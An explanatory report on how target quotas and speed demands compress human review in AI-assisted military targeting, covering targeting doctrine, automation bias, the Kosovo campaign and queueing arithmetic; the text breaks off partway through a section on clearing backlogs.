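# How demands for more targets and faster strikes shorten human review in AI-assisted targeting

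## How a target is approved and where AI enters

In AI-assisted targeting, software finds, describes and proposes targets for a military force, while people decide whether to attack them. An unapproved proposal is called a target nomination. Analysts, lawyers and commanders review each nomination, and the force needs their agreement before it attacks. Much of these reviewers' work is target validation, which means checking that the nominated person, place or object is what the proposer took it for and that the force may lawfully attack it.

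The United States and NATO organise this work in a six-phase sequence called the joint targeting cycle ("joint" because the army, navy and air force share it). Many other armed forces use something similar. The American version is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), and NATO's is in *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). Both manuals describe how staffs should work, but staffs do not always work that way. Commanders may depart from the American manual in exceptional circumstances, and staffs may run several phases at once.

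### One building, six phases

Suppose that a drone camera records trucks unloading long crates at a warehouse on the edge of a town.

In the first phase, which ends before the drone takes off, the commander sets objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and may name someone else to validate the targets. If one objective is to stop rocket fire on a nearby city, a rocket store is worth looking for, but a disused barracks may not be.

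Most of the work to identify the building happens in phase 2, target development. Intelligence analysts study the enemy's rocket force as a system, with its launchers, stores, crews and roads, and work out where a warehouse like this one would fit. An analyst opens an electronic folder for the building and records its identification, description, location, function and significance. NATO defines positive identification as reasonable certainty that an object is a valid military objective. It covers both function and location, so the analyst has to show that the enemy keeps rockets in the warehouse and that the warehouse stands at the recorded coordinates.

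An American commander can then ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet the target. This step is optional, and the commander is not bound by the agencies' answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target this way because it would strain the agencies and leave too few analysts for the targets with the highest risk of a mistake. The US military therefore already had a rule for rationing scrutiny in 2018.

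Staff also check the building against the no-strike list, a register of places that law or policy protects, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that newer editions have replaced, each regional command keeps the list for its own area and draws on databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. The check will miss a protected site, such as a clinic that opened last month, until someone adds it to the list.

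The folder then goes to a validation board. In a NATO operation, the commander of the joint force chairs the board or delegates the chair, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board considers whether a strike on the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own limits on when it may use force) permit it, and whether the sources behind the folder are credible. The lawyer advises and can ask for more intelligence, but the commander is responsible for the decision. The allies disagree about what to do when staff are unsure whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action. NATO's doctrine tells staff to presume that it is not, but the United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption. The same weak evidence might therefore be enough for one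 staff but not for another.

If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on striking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A force that keeps adding to such lists before or during a war builds up a target bank, which is a stored list of developed targets.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, weaponeers (the specialists who match weapons to targets) work out which weapon, with what fuze and angle of fall, would destroy the rockets with the least damage around them. A trained analyst prepares the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the strike would cause. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one, which has five levels. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) lists them as initial, general, weaponeering, refined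 and casualty analysis. The analyst goes only as far as the case requires. If nothing civilian lies within reach of the weapon's effects, the work can end at level one. At level five, the analyst uses population density tables to estimate how many people the strike would kill or injure. The course takes five days. Students must score at least 80 per cent on both exams to pass, and anyone who fails either one must repeat the whole course. The course covers the automated tools last, after the exams.

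The estimate depends on the target having been identified correctly. In their 2015 revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the method to make clear that positive identification is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. The analyst starts from the premise that the warehouse holds rockets. If it is really a bakery, a careful count of the neighbours at risk does not protect the people working inside. Under US doctrine, nobody may authorise a strike on a casualty figure alone, and cases that exceed the regional command's limits for collateral damage go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

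The commander decides in phase 4. Staff rank the targets that the air, land and sea commands want to hit in a given period, and draw a line where aircraft and munitions will probably run out. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list. The commander normally sees only the ranked list and a briefing, so the approval depends heavily on the folders they are based on.

In phase 5, the unit that will carry out the strike plans it in detail, and staff recheck the target because the crates may have gone or families may have moved in. The attackers have to cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In phase 6, assessment, staff estimate the damage, including any harm to civilians, and recommend either striking again or removing the warehouse from the list.

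### Planned targets and sudden ones

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, in which staff develop and validate a known target ahead of time, often days or weeks before the strike. Dynamic targeting is for targets that emerge, or that staff decide to hit, during operations already under way, usually within the current 24-hour period. Staff then follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means confirming what the target is and exactly where it is. The "target" step includes most of the review: validation, the legal check, the collateral damage estimate, the choice of weapon and the decision itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time because of its many requirements, and they allow staff to begin it before the earlier steps are finished. When a single aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, coordination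 and approval may take much less time.

The two categories overlap, and the amount of earlier work behind a same-day decision varies a great deal.

| Type of target | Example | Work left for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | The warehouse, due for a strike at 2 a.m. on Tuesday | Confirm that nothing has changed |
| On-call | A rocket launcher that staff expect to find and have planned for | Locate it, confirm its identity, check its surroundings |
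| Unscheduled | A command post on the target list but not in today's plan | Recheck the folder, settle weapon and collateral damage estimate, get approval |
| Unanticipated | A vehicle that nobody had on file | Everything, from identification to legal review |

Review time is the time a reviewer spends working on one target, excluding the time the target waits in the queue. If a lawyer reads a folder for four minutes after it has waited six hours, the review time is four minutes. That might be ample for the scheduled warehouse, because other people have spent weeks on the folder, but it might be all the legal scrutiny the unanticipated vehicle gets. A short review time alone is therefore weak evidence of how well people checked the target. Long preparation doesn't guarantee that a folder is accurate either, because it can be out of date if the building has changed hands and nobody has looked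 again.

The same standards of diligence apply in principle to both kinds of targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a dynamic target may have a less detailed file. They treat a target as fully developed once there is "sufficient" intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which is a judgement with no minimum time or number of sources. For the most urgent targets, such as an enemy leader who has just been located, the commander may also knowingly accept a higher risk. The manual's remedy for haste is to coordinate and decide as much as possible beforehand, which works only for targets that someone foresaw.

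### Where software enters

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions, while a person formally decides. For example, a program might mark the warehouse as a probable rocket store, for an analyst to accept or reject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides these systems' tasks into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (such as where enemy troops will move) and recommending.

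Armed forces have used decision support tools for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output, and an officer can redo the calculation by hand. Systems that learn from large amounts of data are harder to check because it is often difficult to trace how they got from input to output. A reviewer who doubts the result has to go back to the original video and intercepted messages, which takes time.

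Software could assist in nearly every phase of the warehouse case. Image recognition can pick the trucks out of hours of drone footage. Data fusion can link the footage to a phone signal and an old satellite photograph and show all three on one map. If the possible target is a person, a program may score how closely that person's contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. Other programs rank the candidates, propose a weapon and an aircraft to carry it, or help with the collateral damage estimate. The US military manages much of its targeting workflow on a software platform called the Maven Smart System.

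Decision-support systems are used across the targeting cycle, whereas autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, operate only in the execution phase. Blanchard and Bruun explain that a misidentification by an autonomous weapon can lead immediately to an attack, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. Human review can therefore prevent that harm, but only if reviewers actually check the system's output.

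Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. An analyst shows it by accepting the warehouse as a target because the screen labels it a rocket store, or by overlooking the clinic next door because the screen shows no label there. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can end up as a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human part in the decision, when some uses seem to weaken it. When the same software both nominates the warehouse and fills its folder, the reviewer may be testing the software's conclusion against evidence that the software selected.

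Software that finds the right ten seconds of video could give an analyst more time to examine them, so using AI doesn't have to shorten the check. Whether the analyst gets that time depends on how many targets the force wants and how soon it wants them.

Throughput is the number of targets that pass a given stage in a given time. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. That figure is throughput at the first stage and doesn't show how many of those targets a legal staff could review. Operational tempo is the pace at which a force carries out operations, here mainly strikes. RUSI cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or about 75 an hour. It attributes that scale to decades of accumulated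 data, so many of the approvals may have resembled the scheduled warehouse more than the unknown vehicle.

A force can nominate more targets by running more software, but it cannot add lawyers, board members and qualified analysts nearly as fast. When many more targets arrive and commanders want each one struck sooner, these reviewers are likely to have less time to check each target.

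## Why commanders ask for more targets, faster

Commanders wanted more targets long before software could propose them. Sometimes they name a figure. A target quota is a number of targets that staff are ordered, or feel expected, to produce or strike in a set period. Commanders can also press for more without naming a figure, for example by asking every morning why the list is so short. Designers of a new targeting system may also set a goal for what it should eventually be able to handle. Unlike a written quota, which records what commanders told their staff to do, a design goal records what planners hope for, and reviewers may never have worked under it. Informal pressure can matter as much as a quota, but it leaves few documents, so most of the evidence for it is testimony.

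### Vietnam's body counts

For much of the Vietnam War, the United States tried to win by attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so commanders counted the dead. Units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed. Officers knew their superiors would compare these figures, so units had no incentive to report that some of the dead might have been civilians.

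American officials also rated villages under the Hamlet Evaluation System, on measures such as enemy presence and government control, and used the ratings to track the progress of the war. The inputs were subjective and people manipulated some of the data, so the ratings poorly reflected life in the villages. Critics later coined the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary Robert McNamara, for the habit of relying on what can be counted and ignoring the rest.

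A body count measures results, which come well after someone nominates or approves a target. It can still affect those decisions, because hesitating over a target lowers the unit's body count. Vietnam is therefore good evidence that a measure of success can pressure people even if nobody orders a quota, but it offers little evidence about review time, since soldiers in a firefight had no target folder or validation board.

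### Kosovo: from 50 targets to 900

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its repression of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first plan was for a few days of strikes on about 50 preapproved targets. That evening the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said in a television interview that she did not expect a long operation (quoted in *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999), but it lasted 78 days. Deputy defense secretary Hamre told Congress that NATO had attacked over 900 targets, up from the 50 or so approved at the start (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999).

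NATO planners had data on far more than 50 targets, but the member states had agreed only to limited action. To keep the campaign going, the allies had to approve more targets faster, and they did this partly by changing who reviewed which targets. Human Rights Watch quotes the US defense secretary, William Cohen, as saying that NATO's military commanders soon received authority to approve entire classes of targets. Political leaders continued to review sensitive targets, such as those in central Belgrade or those where a strike was likely to kill many civilians. At a summit on 23 April, the allies also widened the target set to include military industry and news media.

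*Bombing by Committee* (Priest, 1999), a Washington Post report on how the allies chose targets, describes a conversation on 3 April in which the French president, Jacques Chirac, asked Bill Clinton for a say in all crucial decisions. Clinton replied that target approval was already too slow, and proposed that the leaders agree in advance on the kinds of strike each could veto.

The push for speed weakened some checks less than others. Planners told the three main leaders that, at worst, a strike on the Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade would kill 350 people, including 250 civilians in nearby flats. On 12 April, warplanes were already on their way to the headquarters and other targets when the Pentagon heard that journalists were inside the building. The acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the jets to turn round. French officials later asked for more time to study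 the target, and NATO hit it on 21 April.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, reportedly wanted a list of 2,000 targets. That would be more than twice as many as NATO eventually attacked. Hamre's testimony does not include this figure, so it is safer to treat it as a reported goal than as a documented quota.

### Did the demand for targets lead to the embassy bombing?

On 7 May, American B-2 bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring more than 20. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary of the newspaper's 2000 investigation by the American media watchdog FAIR, describes how the error happened. An analyst in the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no experience of targeting, looked for the agency on a 1997 map that had no street numbers.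 The analyst estimated its position from addresses on parallel streets and picked the embassy by mistake, then downloaded a targeting form from a Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There, the proposal looked more advanced than it was. The Joint Chiefs never reviewed it thoroughly, for reasons the newspaper could not establish. The no-strike check also failed, because American databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier.

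Some evidence suggests that pressure to nominate targets played a part. Priest writes that the CIA did not usually develop targets in the middle of a war but "had been asked to help out", and that after the strikes of 7 May there was hardly an important target left to hit in the capital. Roy Krieger, a lawyer for one of the CIA officers the agency punished, said the officers had been asked to improvise. Krieger was defending a client, and his remarks appear in a report by the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet.

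Other accounts fit the pressure theory poorly. According to FAIR's summary, the Counter-Proliferation Division nominated the target on its own initiative, apparently without a request from NATO or the Pentagon. The CIA's internal *China Embassy Bombing Memo* of 21 May 1999 records that the agency's Balkan task force had offered ideas for potential targets but had not formally nominated any. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reports that the CIA's director told Congress the agency had selected only one target in the whole campaign. An agency working to a quota would probably have nominated more. Both versions could be partly true if someone made a general request for help and an inexperienced office chose to answer it.

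It is even harder to show that reviewers missed the error because they were in a hurry. Eight days before the strike, a second CIA analyst warned that the procurement agency was about 1,000 yards south of the building on the list. The analyst later received six more images that confirmed the doubt, and raised it with military officers in Naples. The officers said afterwards that the warning had not sounded serious enough to take the target off the list. There was time to stop the strike, but the analyst had no authority to review targets.

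Hamre also pointed out that the folder did not record how the analyst had located the building, and that senior officers did not normally question locations at the approval stage. He believed they would have questioned this one if they had known the method. An extra hour with the same folder would probably not have helped them. The demand for targets may explain why an untrained office was proposing one, but the known failures in the review had more to do with missing information and unclear responsibility than with a lack of time.

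Hamre also asked whether it was too easy to put a target on the list, and concluded that it was not. He was defending his own department, and he told Congress of only 30 instances of unintended damage in the whole war. Human Rights Watch's *Kosovo*, a report on civilian deaths in the campaign, counts three to four times as many confirmed incidents as American officials had stated. Hamre wanted better checks, but he said any remedy had to be balanced against the need for efficient operations in wartime.

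### Planning for hundreds of targets a day

Nine hundred targets in 78 days is about 12 a day. Hart (2025), a retired British air vice-marshal, writes in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article for the alliance's air power centre in Germany, that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 a day in Libya in 2011. He expects a war against a major power to require hundreds a day. He blames the low figure in Libya largely on the targeting system and only partly on a shortage of aircraft. Targeteers, the staff who develop targets, need formal training and accreditation, so NATO has a limited number of them. Hart wants to use AI and large-scale cloud computing to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding targeteers. He works as an adviser for Oracle, which sells cloud computing and could supply what he proposes.

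RUSI attributes a still larger figure, 3,000 targets a day, to a European general, although this is for targets identified, while the Kosovo and Libya figures are for targets attacked. It is an aspiration, and nobody has shown that any staff has been ordered to meet it.

The size of a possible enemy helps explain such numbers. The head of the British Army wants one brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a formation several times its size. RUSI estimates that the headquarters alone of such an army would present 40 to 45 potential targets, including fallback sites. Radar could reveal scores of guns and perhaps hundreds of vehicles or people on foot, and the whole army might contain thousands of possible targets spread over thousands of square kilometres. Staff used to planning one sensitive strike over several weeks could not keep up with that many targets.

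In May 2025 the British government announced the Digital Targeting Web, a system to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025) reports that officials told defence companies they wanted more "targeting scale, pace and precision by 2030", but had set no overall measures of success. Slides from a March 2026 industry day, which RUSI cites in its 2026 paper, include a goal of "XX targets in XX time". Either the planners had not settled the figures or someone had withheld them. This is a design goal, and it doesn't show that British staff are now working to a quota.

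Another principle on the slides is "automation by default, human by exception". It could affect reviewers more than any number would, because a target that triggers no exception might never reach them. The effect depends largely on which steps the planners mean to automate. Automating the transfer of coordinates between computers would leave the reviewer's job intact, but automating validation would replace much of it. RUSI found that practitioners had no shared understanding of how their roles would change. British policy still requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is also open to wide interpretation.

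The slides also contain the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI thinks this misunderstands what safeguards are for. It argues that legal reviews and technical checks are additional steps, which can no more speed up a targeting cycle than friction can speed up a moving object. That comparison is a little too strong, because lawyers can settle some questions before a war starts, such as which classes of target a junior commander may approve, and this makes many later decisions faster. Somebody must still check that a particular building belongs to the approved class. If the organisation expects legal work to increase tempo, a lawyer who asks for another hour may have to justify the delay as well as explain their doubts about the target.

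Officials responsible for British policy told RUSI that they were trying to increase speed and capacity while maintaining quality. Several practitioners doubted that the present safeguards were worth the time and questioned whether targeting needs such rigorous legal and ethical checks. RUSI's research received funding from the technology and defence companies Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, though the institute says it kept its independence.

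Automation may also leave fewer people to check targets. RUSI expects common software platforms to reduce the number of targeting staff a force needs, because the software takes over some tasks and makes others redundant. Cutting jobs that consist of copying data between systems may be reasonable, but the same analysts may also notice when a photograph is old. A force that cuts their posts in peacetime cannot quickly train replacements when the target list grows.

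RUSI expects that in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, most decisions would pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. Ministers who are used to following individual operations would not have time to look at each one, and the enemy might cut their communications. A target could then pass through fewer levels of review even if nobody had decided to shorten any single review.

### The Pentagon's race and Ukraine's points

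In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the US administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy as a memo containing orders and deadlines. The department told its staff that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". It ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects. A new board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The department treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

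Most of the memo is about getting AI into use quickly. Its goals include having the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, also spoke of "AI deployment velocity metrics" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy contains no quota of targets, and "speed wins" should not be read as an instruction to approve strikes faster.

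The memo lists testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, so reviewers might receive software that has had less testing. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to executing the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises that the system will turn findings into options for commanders "within seconds". It also states that the system does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If the options do arrive in seconds, human review will take up most of the remaining time, and anyone who wants a faster cycle will have to look for ways to shorten that review.

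Ukraine awards its drone units points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. To earn points, units submit video of their strikes, and officials confirm the hits. Different targets earn different numbers of points, so the government can steer crews towards the ones it most wants destroyed. Units can take part in this incentive scheme without having a quota to fill.

It has two advantages over the body counts of the Vietnam War. Claims need video evidence, which makes successes harder to invent, and equipment goes to units that have shown they can use it. But confirmation comes after the strike, and a crew that holds fire because it is unsure of a target earns nothing. This gives crews a motive to strike when they are unsure, though it does not prove that they do.

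### The military case for speed

Some targets move before a slow staff can approve a strike. If a rocket launcher stays in one place for ten minutes and approval takes twenty, the approval comes too late, however careful it was, and the launcher can fire again from somewhere else. Air defence radars are easiest to find while they are transmitting. According to RUSI, satellite pictures often arrive too late to locate a moving unit, which is why intercepted signals have become so important in Ukraine. Commanders faced the same problem in 1999. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study by the American research institute RAND, describes "flex" missions in which aircraft took off without assigned coordinates and looked for certain kinds of target from the air.

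Delay can also get a force's own soldiers killed. RUSI reports that one Russian army recently had 170 drone crews trying to stop enemy troops from moving or receiving supplies. Some crews drop grenades at short range, while others help direct ballistic missiles at targets 100 kilometres away. Soldiers within reach of such a crew are in danger for as long as it keeps operating. Hart argues that some tactical targets, such as enemy artillery, need a response faster than human decision-making allows.

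Slow targeting may also harm civilians. Estimates of the number of people displaced in Kosovo rose from 240,000 in March 1999 to 600,000 by early April, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work*. NATO's plan concentrated on fixed targets and sent out only a few groups of aircraft each night, so NATO could do little quickly about the Yugoslav offensive. Faster targeting would not necessarily have stopped it.

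The enemy is also trying to act first. The stated vision for the Digital Targeting Web, quoted by the UK Defence Journal, is to "sense, understand, decide, act and assess faster than they can". Military planners call this decision advantage, which means making more and better decisions than the enemy, and making them faster. Some practitioners told RUSI that legal safeguards create an unacceptable risk because NATO's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules. This is the weakest part of the case for speed, since the law of war binds a force whatever its enemy does. A force under attack would still need to decide quickly even if both sides obeyed the law.

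Targeting can become faster without review becoming less careful. In Libya, an officer who worked with Hart complained of obsolete technology and "Post-it note" methods. In Iraq and Afghanistan, forces often sent data from aircraft to another continent for analysis and waited for the results. If software removes these delays, a force can strike sooner while the reviewer spends as long on the target as before. Hart also believes that a visible ability to strike many targets would help deter an attack.

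These arguments are much stronger for a launcher in an empty field, which may disappear within minutes, than for a bridge, which will still be there tomorrow. Hart accepts this, and proposes a "command rheostat" that would keep tight human control over the most sensitive targets and allow complete autonomy in some other situations. The difficult cases are targets that can move and are close to civilians. RUSI points out that a radio signal alone may not justify a strike on them, because direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range and the enemy can transmit false signals. Staff then need a closer look from a drone, aircraft or satellite, and others may be waiting for the same sensor.

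### When the count becomes the aim

RUSI mainly objects that target counts can replace strategy. Fast, decentralised strikes could wear an enemy down without defeating it. For example, a brigade might use its drones and artillery to hunt enemy drone crews one by one, when the same effort against a supply depot or railway yard would have kept those crews away from the front. RUSI finds some evidence from Ukraine that searching for drone crews can divert surveillance from more important targets. Ammunition is also limited, so a force that can find more targets than it can hit needs to be more selective.

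RUSI adds that neither Israel's war in Gaza nor the American and Israeli war with Iran can yet be considered a strategic victory, despite the historic speed and scale of the strikes. A high strike count therefore does not guarantee success. But counting strikes may not have caused the failure, since both wars had political aims that bombing might not have achieved at any speed.

The Kosovo war suggests how a target count can take the place of a plan. Yugoslavia eventually gave in, but Priest reports that NATO's commanders were never sure what it would take to break the will of its president, Slobodan Milosevic. Commanders who don't know which target will end a war have a reason to ask for more targets.

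A validation board is supposed to check whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives, and to reject targets that are lawful but pointless. If the objective is to hit a certain number of targets each day, every lawful target serves it, so the board loses one of its reasons to reject a target.

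## How machine target lists outgrow the time to check them

Until recently, the work of finding targets limited how many reached reviewers. Someone had to watch the footage, spot a possible target and open a file on it, so the number of nominations depended on the number of analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes drones over Iraq and Afghanistan that sometimes filmed around the clock while nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the institute that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software can go through all of them, so how many targets are nominated no longer depends on how many people are looking, but people still have to check each nomination.

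### How a threshold becomes a list

Some targeting programs compare each candidate with examples of what the force is looking for and score how closely it matches, say from 0 to 100. The scores rank everything the sensors recorded, most of which has no military value. To turn this ranking into a list of nominations, somebody picks a threshold and sends every candidate that scores at or above it to the reviewers.

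Suppose a program scores every vehicle that drones film in one day behind a front line by how closely its shape, route and stops resemble those of an enemy army truck. The figures below are invented.

| Cut-off | Vehicles on the list | Added by this step | Army trucks among those added | Review work at one hour per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 40 | 36 (90%) | 40 hours |
| 80 | 130 | 90 | 63 (70%) | 130 hours |
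| 70 | 400 | 270 | 108 (40%) | 400 hours |
| 60 | 1,000 | 600 | 90 (15%) | 1,000 hours |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 60 takes almost no extra computing, because the program has already scored every vehicle, but it raises the human work from 40 hours to 1,000. At a cut-off of 90, reviewers spend a little over an hour for each army truck they confirm, but for the last 600 vehicles they spend nearly seven hours per truck. Those vehicles probably need more than an hour each, since a low score may mean a blurred picture or a single sighting, and the reviewer would have to look for more evidence.

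A commander may still have a good reason to lower the cut-off. At 90, the list contains only 36 of the 297 army trucks that a cut-off of 60 would find. If the force is short of targets, lowering the cut-off is an obvious way to find the other 261. Staff can change the setting in the middle of a war, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza.

A reviewer could easily misread a score of 65 as a 65 per cent chance that the vehicle was an army truck, which would be a large overestimate. In this example, 70 per cent of the vehicles that score between 80 and 89 are army trucks, but only 15 per cent of those between 60 and 69 are. The force can find out the true share only by checking a sample of vehicles thoroughly, which also takes reviewers' time. It would have to check a new sample whenever conditions changed, for example if the enemy began moving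 supplies in civilian lorries. GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2026), introducing an interview with Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the Pentagon's Maven programme, warns that algorithms fail when the battlefield changes.

### Minutes per check

A simple formula gives the average time available:

minutes per check = (reviewers × effective hours × 60) ÷ (targets per day × checks per target)

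Effective hours are the hours a reviewer spends reviewing, excluding briefings, handovers and meals. A check is one reviewer examining one target, such as an analyst confirming what it is or a lawyer deciding whether the force may attack it.

In an illustrative example that does not describe any real staff, eight reviewers each have six effective hours a day, or 2,880 minutes in total, and each target needs two checks. At 40 targets a day, each check can last 36 minutes. At 400 targets it can last 3.6 minutes, and at 1,000 about 86 seconds.

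That assumes all eight can do either check. If six are analysts who check identity and two are lawyers, the lawyers run short of time sooner.

| Targets a day | Average for all eight | Identity check (six analysts) | Legal check (two lawyers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 minutes | 54 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 400 | 3.6 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 130 seconds | 43 seconds |

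The formula also gives the number of reviewers a force would need to keep 36 minutes per check. It would need 80 for 400 targets a day, 200 for 1,000, and 600 for the 3,000 that one European general hopes to identify daily, if all of them went to review. The original eight reviewers would have 29 seconds for each of those 3,000 targets.

Hart proposes roughly ten times as many targets for NATO with the same staff. That would leave about a tenth of the time for each check, unless software also removed some of the work.

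Reviewers do not have to divide their time equally among targets. If 360 of the 400 daily targets are simple, such as guns in open fields, and each takes 90 seconds to check, reviewers can spend more than 22 minutes on each of the other 40. But somebody has to decide which targets are simple, and that decision can be wrong. If staff rely on the program's confidence score, a school bus that the program labels as an army truck with a high score will get the 90-second check.

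The formula also leaves out work done before the day of the strike, so a short check is less worrying for a target with a well-developed folder than for one found that morning.

Critics believe that reviewers in real operations are running short of time. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, many analysts say the risk of error rises as people get less time to review targeting decisions derived from AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The arithmetic makes the concern plausible, but calculating the review time per target in a real operation requires knowing how many reviewers it had and how many targets reached them. RUSI finds very little detailed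 public data on whether the checks in recent campaigns were sufficient.

### Delay before overload

The capacity formula treats the day as a single block of time, but targets arrive unevenly. One drone flight may bring in twenty and the next none. A reviewer who is idle at nine cannot save that hour for the rush at ten, so queues form even when the day has enough review time in total.

Imagine one reviewer who clears ten targets an hour on average, or one every six minutes. Targets arrive at random, some take longer to review than others, and the reviewer handles them in order of arrival. The standard formula for such a queue is:

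mean hours in the system = 1 ÷ (10 − arrivals per hour)

With eight arrivals an hour, a target spends an average of half an hour in the system, with 24 minutes waiting and six under review. With 9.5 arrivals, it spends two hours. The workload has risen by less than a fifth, but the delay has quadrupled, and an average of 19 targets are waiting or under review. At ten arrivals an hour, the average delay grows without limit. The reviewer works as fast as targets arrive on average, but cannot make up for time spent idle when no targets are waiting, so the queue keeps growing over the long run.

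Unlike this model, real staffs have several reviewers and move urgent cases to the front, which shortens the wait for some targets and lengthens it for others. Delays would be longer if targets arrived in batches, as they might after a satellite pass.

At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the reviewer still has a little spare time, but targets spend an average of two hours in the system, and a rocket launcher may have moved long before then. If the reviewer cuts the average check from six minutes to five, they can clear 12 targets an hour, and the mean time in the system falls by four-fifths, to 24 minutes. Staff therefore have a strong reason to shorten checks well before the workload exceeds their capacity.

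Adding a second reviewer of the same speed to the same queue would do even better. The average target would get through in less than eight minutes, and each check could still take six. But the force has to find and train that person, whereas the first reviewer can cut a minute from each check immediately. The commander waiting for the target will also notice a two-hour delay, but probably not that the reviewer looked at one photograph instead of two.

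Waiting also creates work, because somebody has to look again before the strike if the scene may have changed. A truck that was alone on a road at noon may be parked beside a clinic by two. If one target in 19 goes back to the reviewer for a second check, arrivals rise from 9.5 to ten an hour, and the queue never reaches a stable length.

Researchers have studied the same trade-off in civilian work, where running one more test on a case keeps the others waiting. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (2013) models the problem as a series of imperfect tests to identify what type of customer has arrived. In the model, whether to run another test depends on how sure the tester already is. Kremer and de Véricourt (2022), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, gave people a similar task in the laboratory and let unattended cases build up. The participants showed several biases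 when weighing the value of more information against the delay to other cases. People who review targets may therefore not shorten their checks by the right amount when a queue forms.

According to *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, managing a queue of cases efficiently includes deciding some of them on very little information, or none. That may be reasonable when a wrong diagnosis does little harm compared with making everyone else wait. In targeting, delay mostly hurts the force and the people it is defending, while a wrong identification may kill civilians who have no say in how long the check should take. The right length for a check depends on how much weight the force gives to those civilians, which queueing theory can't be used to determine.

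### Ways to clear a backlog

A staff with a growing backlog can reduce it in several ways, some of which give each target as much scrutiny as before.

Adding qualified reviewers makes more time for checking targets. Officers borrowed from other desks would add time too, but their checks would be less useful if they couldn't read a radar image or apply the rules of engagement. Some checks also have to wait for a drone or satellite to take a closer look, and more lawyers would not shorten that wait.

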